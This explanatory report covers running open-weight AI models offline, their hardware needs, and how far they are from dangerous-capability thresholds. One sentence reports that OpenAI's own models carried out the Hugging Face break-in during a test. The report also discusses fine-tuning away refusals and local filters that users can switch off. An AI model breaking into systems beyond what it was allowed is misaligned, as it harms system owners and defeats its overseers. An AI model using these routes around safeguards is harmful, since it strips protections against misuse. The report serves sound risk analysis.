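# Offline use of open-weight AI models and how far they are from dangerous-capability thresholds

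## What does it mean to run an open-weight model offline?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, modify and share. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Someone with enough computer memory can run a downloaded copy without an internet connection. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it by sending requests over the internet.

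The difference matters for safety because many of AI companies' safeguards against misuse run on those servers. Developers and governments have also started to set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as biology or hacking at which they want extra safeguards. Open-weight models are catching up with the closed models for which developers first wrote such thresholds. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

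### From a file on disk to an answer

The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that each set how strongly one node in a neural network influences another. During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the network predicts a huge body of text well. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of its two models at 116.8 billion parameters, in a file of about 61 gibibytes.

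To get an answer, the user runs a program that loads this file from disk into memory and splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through the model's layers (36 in the larger gpt-oss model), combining them with the weights by multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary (201,088 in gpt-oss). The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes through the layers. This process, called inference, needs no network connection because it is arithmetic on numbers already in the machine.

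The user needs an internet connection beforehand to download the model file. According to *Offline Operation*, a help page for the popular desktop program LM Studio, which runs models, the internet is required to search for models, download them and update the software. Once a model is on the machine, the user can chat with it, ask it about their own documents and serve it to other computers on a local network without an internet connection.

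People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Some also come with restrictive licences, but a licence is a weak control once the developer has released the file. Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used it for military purposes.

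### Self-hosted, offline and air-gapped

A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, which can be an internet-connected server in someone else's data centre. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, the company behind the main download site for open models, describes an example from July 2026. While investigating a break-in to the company's systems, staff first sent the attack logs to leading models through commercial interfaces. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, without having to disconnect it from the internet. The analysis went ahead, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's environment.

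Using an open-weight model through somebody else's service again puts a provider between the user and the model, even though the weights may be just as public. Ollama, another program for running models, offers both local and cloud-hosted models. The company doesn't see what people type to a local model, but it does process the prompts they send to its cloud.

Offline use means the user has chosen to run the model without a network connection. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a couple of favourite open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses, and describes the result as "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". A journalist whose article he quotes ran a very small Llama model on an old iPhone 12, and it constantly made things up. The quality of the model a person can run offline depends mostly on the device's memory. The choice to stay offline is easy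 to reverse. In Ollama, one line in a settings file turns off cloud models and web search, and the user can turn them back on by deleting that line.

The operator of an air-gapped machine keeps it off outside networks, so data gets in or out only when someone carries it across, typically on a USB drive or similar device (TechTarget, *air gap (air gapping)*). *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapping for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. A soldier's laptop is a typical case. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the smaller gpt-oss model adapted for military questions. It was designed for air-gapped devices because an enemy may destroy the data centre or the link to it, and because security rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime.

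Closed models can also run on air-gapped systems. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had installed a model based on GPT-4, which is closed, in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The developer and the customer agreed to the installation, and the weights never became public.

### The same weights can do more or less

Three more terms appear throughout the evidence on dangerous abilities, and each describes a way the same weights can perform at very different levels.

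A reasoning model generates intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens in total, before it gives its final answer. Users of gpt-oss can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a short instruction. In OpenAI's tests on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% on low effort and 92.5% on high, with the same weights and no tools. Higher effort takes more time and electricity because longer reasoning requires more passes through the network.

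Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, and it changes the weights. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can do it. To make EdgeRunner 20B, a benign example, FitzGerald and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer records they generated from military documents and websites. They compared the resulting model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four military tests at three effort settings. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

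The ties are weak evidence because three of the tests are small. On the 142-question cyber operations test at medium effort, the fine-tuned model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and that still counted as a tie. The 5,000-question general test is more convincing. The fine-tuned model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort, though it did worse at low effort. So after extra training, a model small enough for a good laptop matched a far stronger one on a narrow body of knowledge. The company wrote the tests and keeps them secret, and they measure recall of military doctrine more than skill.

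A model produces only text, but tools let it act through other software. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, run Python code and call any other function that a developer describes to it. When the model writes a request for a search or a calculation, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. Software that chains many such steps together, with little human direction, turns a model into an agent.

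The documentation for Open WebUI, a chat interface for local models, warns that cloud models, hosted web search and outside sign-in services may stop working offline. Python and search over documents on the machine still work. Losing web access matters most for recent facts. The training data for gpt-oss ends in June 2024, so an offline copy has no later information unless the user supplies it.

### Which safeguards travel with the download

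Developers protect models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are in the weights. The main one is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss. System-level safeguards are the measures around a hosted model, such as classifiers that screen prompts and answers, identity checks, monitoring and account bans.

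Only model-level safeguards come with the model file, and they have a poor record of withstanding determined users. Some developers also publish a filter alongside the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions Shieldstral, a small screening model released by the French company Mistral. Such a filter is useful to a parent or a business building a product. But it runs on the user's machine and the user can leave it off, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* classes external safeguards like this as trivial to disable.

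OpenAI made the same distinction when it published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build the systems around these weights and decide how to keep them safe. Anyone running gpt-oss who wants the protections that surround ChatGPT has to rebuild them.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps four powers that it gives up over a downloaded copy:

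- It can see how people use the model, and look for patterns of misuse. With a downloaded copy it sees nothing unless the user chooses to share it.
- It can patch the model or its filters when someone finds a way around them, and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but as Bengio and colleagues note, it can't make anyone adopt it.
- It can ban people. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic closed and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A person with a downloaded model has no account to close.
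- It can withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an April update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

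Removing an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face makes it hard for casual users to find, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier. Removal doesn't affect copies that people already have.

These powers also cause problems for honest users. The system-level safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators worked as intended, but they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what users gain from having the weights: private hosting, freedom to adapt the model, and a base that no provider can alter or discontinue. A hospital or a bank might want a downloaded model for these reasons, which also make misuse hard to stop.

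### A fact about the weights, or about one copy?

The provider loses those four powers when the user downloads the model, whether or not the user then disconnects. A copy on a rented server with internet access is as far out of the provider's reach as a copy on an offline laptop. The network connection affects whether the copy can search the web, send a message or connect to another computer.

There are two ways to judge how far an open-weight model is from being dangerous. The first treats that distance as a property of the weights. Anyone who has the weights can reconnect the model to the internet, fine-tune it, give it tools and raise its reasoning effort, so it should be judged by the most harmful version a capable person could make. OpenAI's model card leans toward this view, arguing that tests before an open release should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious party could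 make.

The other view treats distance from a threshold as a property of one copy in use, including its hardware, settings, tools and user. The two distances can differ greatly even before anyone retrains the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 5.2% on low reasoning effort without tools and 19.0% on high effort with them. If we know only that someone is running gpt-oss-120b offline, we can't tell which score is closer to what their copy can do.

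## Which open-weight models fit on hardware that people own?

The memory in a person's computer limits which models they can run offline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) tied for the top open-weight score on one composite index. Neither fits on an ordinary laptop or gaming PC. *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability. So the open-weight models closest to a dangerous-capability threshold are mostly too large to run at home. That is changing quickly, partly because small models keep improving and partly because a $10,000 desktop can now hold a compressed GLM-5.3.

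### How much memory a model needs

The size of the weights follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A billion parameters take up 2 GB at 16 bits each, a common starting point. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which rounds the numbers more coarsely. At 4 bits, a billion parameters take up 0.5 GB.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters. OpenAI stores 19.1 billion of them at 4.25 bits each, which takes 10.2 GB, and the other 1.8 billion at 16 bits each, which takes 3.6 GB. The total is about 13.8 GB, so the model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives about 65 GB (61 gibibytes on its model card), so that model fits on a single 80 GB data-centre chip.

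GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so the rule gives 1,500 GB at 16 bits. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the uncompressed file at 1,508 GB and the smallest compressed one at 217 GB. The smallest version is labelled "1-bit", but its size works out to an average of 2.3 bits per parameter, because the label describes only the most heavily compressed parts of the network.

Kimi K3 is even larger. AMD (2026), which makes chips for running such models, reports that the model has 2.78 trillion parameters in a 1.56 TB download, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. According to the model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights. The download is therefore already compact, and making it much smaller would reduce the model's quality.

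The rule covers only the weights. While a model runs, the program also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation, in the key-value cache. High reasoning effort produces more tokens, so it takes more memory as well as more time. Epoch AI estimates that the cache of a typical model takes about 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens, and 15 for the 20,000 tokens that a reasoning model may produce in one answer. The larger figure would be about half the memory of the largest gaming card.

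### Why large models can be fast but still not fit

GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and the router picks 16, so only about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are used for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, as AMD points out. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while its speed depends largely on the number used for each token.

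This design made big models practical on laptops. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, compares two models on a high-end MacBook Pro. A 70-billion-parameter model without experts generated 8 to 12 tokens a second, while the larger gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, generated 40 to 60.

A user without enough fast memory can keep the weights in ordinary server memory and accept slower answers. Featherless, a company that sells access to hosted models, calculates that Kimi K3 could generate at most about 11 tokens a second this way, and expects much less in practice. It considers that speed fine for overnight jobs but too slow for an agent.

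### Three tiers of hardware

A graphics card, or GPU, does the multiplications quickly but has its own limited memory. Apple's computers share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip, so a Mac with a lot of memory can hold a large model. The table uses US card prices from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, Mac prices from Notebookcheck, and server prices from Featherless. For the 512 GB Mac, it uses the expected price given in MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM Launching* (2026) before the computer went on sale.

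| Tier | Hardware | Price in 2026 | Examples of what fits (file size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or consumer card | 16 GB graphics card | $761 | gpt-oss-20b (14 GB) |
| | 32 GB graphics card (RTX 5090) | $4,999 | Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits (15 GB), Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits (17 GB) |
| | MacBook Pro, 128 GB | Top of Apple's laptop range | gpt-oss-120b (65 GB), DeepSeek V4 Flash at mostly 2 bits (81 GB) |
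| Workstation | Mac Studio, 256 GB | $9,499 | GLM-5.3-Flash at 4 bits (200 GB), GLM-5.3 at 2 bits (239 GB) |
| | Mac Studio, 512 GB | Well above $10,000 | GLM-5.3 at 4 bits (467 GB) |
| Multi-GPU server | Eight H200 GPUs, 1,128 GB | $320,000–420,000 | GLM-5.3 at 8 bits (801 GB), Kimi K3 at 2 bits (861 GB) |
| | Sixteen H200 GPUs, 2,256 GB | About $740,000 | Kimi K3 as released (1,560 GB) |

The hardware has become more expensive, although the models have become easier to run. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen another 35% in the three months to November, so the card prices in the table are probably too low.

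The workstation tier matters most for dangerous capabilities because it is the cheapest that can hold a leading open-weight model. Apple (2026) advertises the new Mac Studio for this kind of local AI. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open models, recommends the 239 GB file for machines with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth had already run a 1-bit version of GLM-5.2, a model the same size as GLM-5.3, on a 256 GB Mac Studio at about 21.6 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

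Cornelißen doubts that this helps attackers much, since anyone who can afford such a machine could also pay $20 for access to a closed model. But he adds that no provider can block a self-hosted model, and someone whose requests a provider would refuse would buy the machine for that reason.

There are cheaper ways to run the largest models than buying a server, and Featherless has a commercial interest in making ownership look expensive. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes an enthusiast who ran an 817 GB version of Kimi K3 on four linked 512 GB Macs. Renting is cheaper still for short jobs. At the median price Featherless gives, $4.29 per GPU-hour, sixteen H200s cost about $69 an hour, so an afternoon with the full-quality model costs a few hundred dollars. But the renter isn't offline, and the cloud company can switch the machines off. Hardware prices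 therefore restrict offline use of the largest models far more than they restrict self-hosting.

### What quantisation gives up

Unsloth measured how often each compressed version of GLM-5.3 has the same first choice for the next token as the original:

| File size | Nominal bits | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 217 GB | 1 | 73% |
| 239 GB | 2 | 79% |
| 343 GB | 3 | 89% |
| 467 GB | 4 | 94% |
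| 684 GB | 6 | 97% |

Unsloth calls this figure accuracy, but it measures how often the compressed model and the original prefer the same token, not how many problems the compressed model gets right. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. Still, at 79% agreement, the compressed model would prefer a different token at roughly 2,000 places in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, and some of those will be mistakes.

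Scores on real tasks would be better evidence, but the available estimates are rough. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that models usually lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when reduced to 4 bits. It estimates a slightly bigger loss for DeepSeek V4 Flash at mostly 2 bits. The index combines several benchmarks, and the best open models scored 60 on it in August 2026. Featherless is more pessimistic about Kimi K3. It reports a measurable decline over long chains of reasoning at 2 bits, and says that coding and tool use at 1 bit are so poor that the original model's benchmark results no longer apply. It gives no scores for either version.

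If Featherless is right, the damage is greatest on the kind of long tasks with tools that cyberattacks and autonomous agents involve. Published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 probably overstate what a copy on a 256 GB desktop can do. A 4-bit copy on the 512 GB machine should come much closer to those scores.

### What smaller models give up

The owner of a 256 GB machine could instead run GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai with 320 billion parameters. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports 92% agreement with the original for a 200 GB copy, so this copy should behave much more like the model that produced the published scores.

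At full precision, Flash is close to GLM-5.3 on practical work. It scores 63.4 against GLM-5.3's 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 78.4 against 73.0 on Toolathlon, which tests tool use. It is further behind on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, at 55.3 against 62.5. Unsloth's table for GLM-5.3 includes three cyber tests, but its table for Flash includes none, so we can't judge from these scores how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability the smaller model has.

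The two gpt-oss models show a similar pattern. On the 2025 AIME, at high effort and without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of the larger model. But it scored 71.5% to the larger model's 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 10.8% to 30.0% on the hardest health conversations in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tests to its size.

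Tools narrowed the gap between the two models on Humanity's Last Exam from 4.0 points to 1.7. Without web search, a model has to rely on information retained from training, and a small model retains less of it.

Developers can also improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small Qwen models on answers from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI lists the 32-billion-parameter version at 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size released four months earlier. The 14-billion version scored 48%. OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model of the time, scored 75%. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 61%, so the memory needed to score about 60% fell by about three quarters in four months.

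### How long frontier ability takes to reach a graphics card

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models for a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. It first calculated the largest model that would fit, allowing for 4-bit weights, an 8,000-token conversation and some memory for overheads. The limit was about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best open models under those limits and another to the leading models' scores, and measured the average distance between the lines.

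The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real use than on the tests. But Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory at 4 bits, and users who accept slower answers or heavier compression can run somewhat larger ones.

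This appears to be Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer cards, and its data end with GPT-5. The group's newer figure, a lag of four months since January 2026, covers the best open models of any size, including those that need a server, so we can't use it to judge what runs on a gaming PC.

More recent evidence suggests that progress on fixed hardware hasn't slowed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months, but a model with twice the score isn't twice as able.

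In the article, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for extra safeguards in August 2025, has an index score of 33. In April 2026 Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, and at 4 bits it takes up 15 GB, less than half the memory of one RTX 5090. The index doesn't measure skill at biology, so the newer model isn't necessarily closer to a biological threshold. But a reassuring result for one year's best laptop model may not hold for the next year's.

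In *The Desktop Frontier*, an industry conference talk, Osman (2026) predicted that in about 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash already beats GLM-5.2 on Unsloth's list of coding and agent tests with less than half the parameters, but its smallest version is 93 GB and would have to shrink by about two thirds to fit on the card.

### How many people run models this way?

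Offline use is hard to count because a program without a network connection sends no usage data. Download figures don't show whether someone ran the file on a laptop, on a connected server or at all. Hardware sales give an indirect sign. MacRumors' *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage* (2026) reported that people wanting to run AI agents locally had increased demand for the Mac Studio. It named this as a possible reason for long waits for the 256 GB version, though the memory shortage was probably a reason too.

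The view that most offline users run small models is therefore inferred from prices. A card that runs gpt-oss-20b costs $761, and many people already own a computer that can run it. The cheapest machine in the table that can hold any version of GLM-5.3 costs more than twelve times as much as the card.

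## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and how is distance from one measured?

Anthropic describes its dangerous-capability thresholds as if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will introduce stricter protections. The "if" part usually describes what a person could do with the model, such as make a known biological weapon. It doesn't specify a test score, so people have to judge which scores are high enough, and that leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

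### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and a model at Critical could open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, based partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. For example, evaluators must be able to measure the ability, and people couldn't have caused the harm with the tools of 2021.

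Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new kinds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses an alert threshold as an earlier warning. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind still added precautionary protections.

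In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI use yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark intolerable outcomes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies these lines to seven kinds of risk, including cyberattack, biology and self-replication.

| Developer and area | Lower threshold | What follows | Higher threshold | What follows |
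|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before release | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As above, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | As above |
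| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming (simulated attacks) and security controls | Replaces the world-leading specialist a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | At least the same protections, covering more uses |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, seven areas | Yellow line | Stronger protections and controlled deployment | Red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

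OpenAI's third category is AI self-improvement. OpenAI has no threshold for a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. It lists that ability as a research topic because it doesn't yet understand the threat well enough.

Companies set these thresholds in their own policies and can change them. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and updated it four times between February and July 2026. The May update revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A model's distance from a threshold can therefore change even if the model stays the same. Axios reported in August that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

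Laws are beginning to cover these issues too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. But we can't tell from the amount of computation whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

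### How public weights change what a threshold requires

Under OpenAI's rules, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, even if the company has already assessed the model as a hosted service. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its evaluators should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI doesn't normally require extra measures for a version it has quantised, distilled or fine-tuned from a model below its High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

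The framework doesn't ban the open release of a High model, but the safeguards would be very hard to provide. OpenAI lists three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses to help, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Only the first could apply after a public release, and the model would have to keep refusing even if users retrained it.

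Anthropic's protections at its lower threshold are also hard to apply to an open model. Its classifiers and access controls wouldn't come with the download, and guarding the weights against theft is pointless once they are public. Shanghai AI Laboratory's "controlled deployment" is just as hard to reconcile with a public download. The thresholds describe the same abilities for open and closed models, but crossing the lower one is a much bigger obstacle to an open release than to a closed one.

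A company's thresholds also bind only that company. If an evaluator concludes that a Z.ai model meets OpenAI's definition of High, that finding doesn't oblige Z.ai to do anything.

### Ruling a capability in or out

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its highest settings and the best available supporting software. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model is below or above the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

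Ruling out a capability is difficult because a poor result may only mean that the evaluators failed to elicit the model's full ability. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Before ruling out High capability for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to train the most dangerous version of the model it could.

When a developer hasn't shown that a model has a capability but can't rule it out, it can make a precautionary classification, which means acting as if the model has the capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

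Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had the capability. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench is public, so Astra might have seen material about those flaws in training. OpenAI built another version from 20 more recent flaws, and while working on it Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

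OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at Critical only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, prompted partly by the Astra results and partly by the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own models had carried out during a test. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But OpenAI couldn't have released Astra's weights on the same basis, because several of those safeguards depend on monitoring users and restricting their access.

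Other developers have also had trouble ruling out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that this conclusion was getting harder to establish and relied on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 open and closed models in 2025 and couldn't rule out that most were above the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

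A developer may restrict a closed model as a precaution because its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability. If an open-weight model gets the same scores on those tests, they can't rule out the capability in that model either, but they don't show that the model has it. Matching scores would be stronger evidence if the developer had established that the closed model has the capability, though evaluators would still need to check that the open model performs as well outside the tests.

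### Four measures of distance

One way to measure how close a model is to a threshold is to give it and human experts the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, compares models with experts on troubleshooting laboratory methods. Such tests are easy to repeat for each new model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that by 2025 the best models had beaten experts on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. But the thresholds are closer to describing whether a model enables a novice to do the laboratory work, and a model that gives better written answers than an expert may still not do that.

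An uplift trial measures the help more directly by giving some participants an AI model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, then comparing how well they do. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the AI group had. But a trial with 153 participants doing real laboratory work found no significant effect from mid-2025 models.

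The two results are compatible, because writing a protocol is only part of the work. Marshall and colleagues point out that the laboratory trial also had limited power to detect an effect, since many participants in both groups failed to finish. They add that uplift studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. By the time a study is finished, the models it tested may be well behind current ones.

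A much quicker method is to compare a new model with one that its developer has already classified. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes comparisons that others can use this way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's classification of Opus 4.6 can serve as a rough guide to GLM-5.2.

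The same comparison gives a lag in months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag in cyber ability was about four months. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the lag was six months. Lag is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast closed models are improving as well as on the gap in ability. If closed models improved twice as fast, the same gap would be half as many months.

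CAISI didn't fine-tune away GLM-5.2's trained refusals, so its results don't show the worst the model could do. The refusals may not have affected the cyber scores much, since GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing attacks. CAISI tested an 8-bit version on data-centre chips, not a heavily compressed desktop copy.

### What 400 points mean

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

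p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of models' results. For its overall scale, it used 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, CAISI can compare models that haven't all been tested on the same tasks.

CAISI's charts show ability in points, with 400 points equal to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings use the same convention. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so:

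new odds = old odds × 10^(points ÷ 400)

Take a model with a 50% chance of solving a task, which means odds of 1 to 1. For a model 200 points stronger, the odds are 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as high. That gives odds of 3.2 to 1 and a success rate of 3.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 76%. The same gap has a different effect on easier and harder tasks:

| Weaker model's success rate | Model 200 points stronger | Model 400 points stronger |
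|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Two models can get almost the same score on an easy benchmark and still be far apart on harder tasks, which is a good reason to compare open and closed models in points rather than raw percentages.

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but in CAISI's own cyber results, the ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6% on a set of hacking puzzles, but lost by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the puzzles and 21.4% on ExploitBench. If we treat each percentage as the success rate on a typical task, GLM-5.2 was roughly 190 points behind Mythos Preview on the puzzles and 280 points behind on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench gap is probably more relevant to OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which specifically mention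 finding and exploiting flaws.

The scale also has no score that corresponds to High or Critical. Points measure the distance between two models, so converting them into a distance from a threshold requires a model whose classification we trust.

### Absolute and marginal risk

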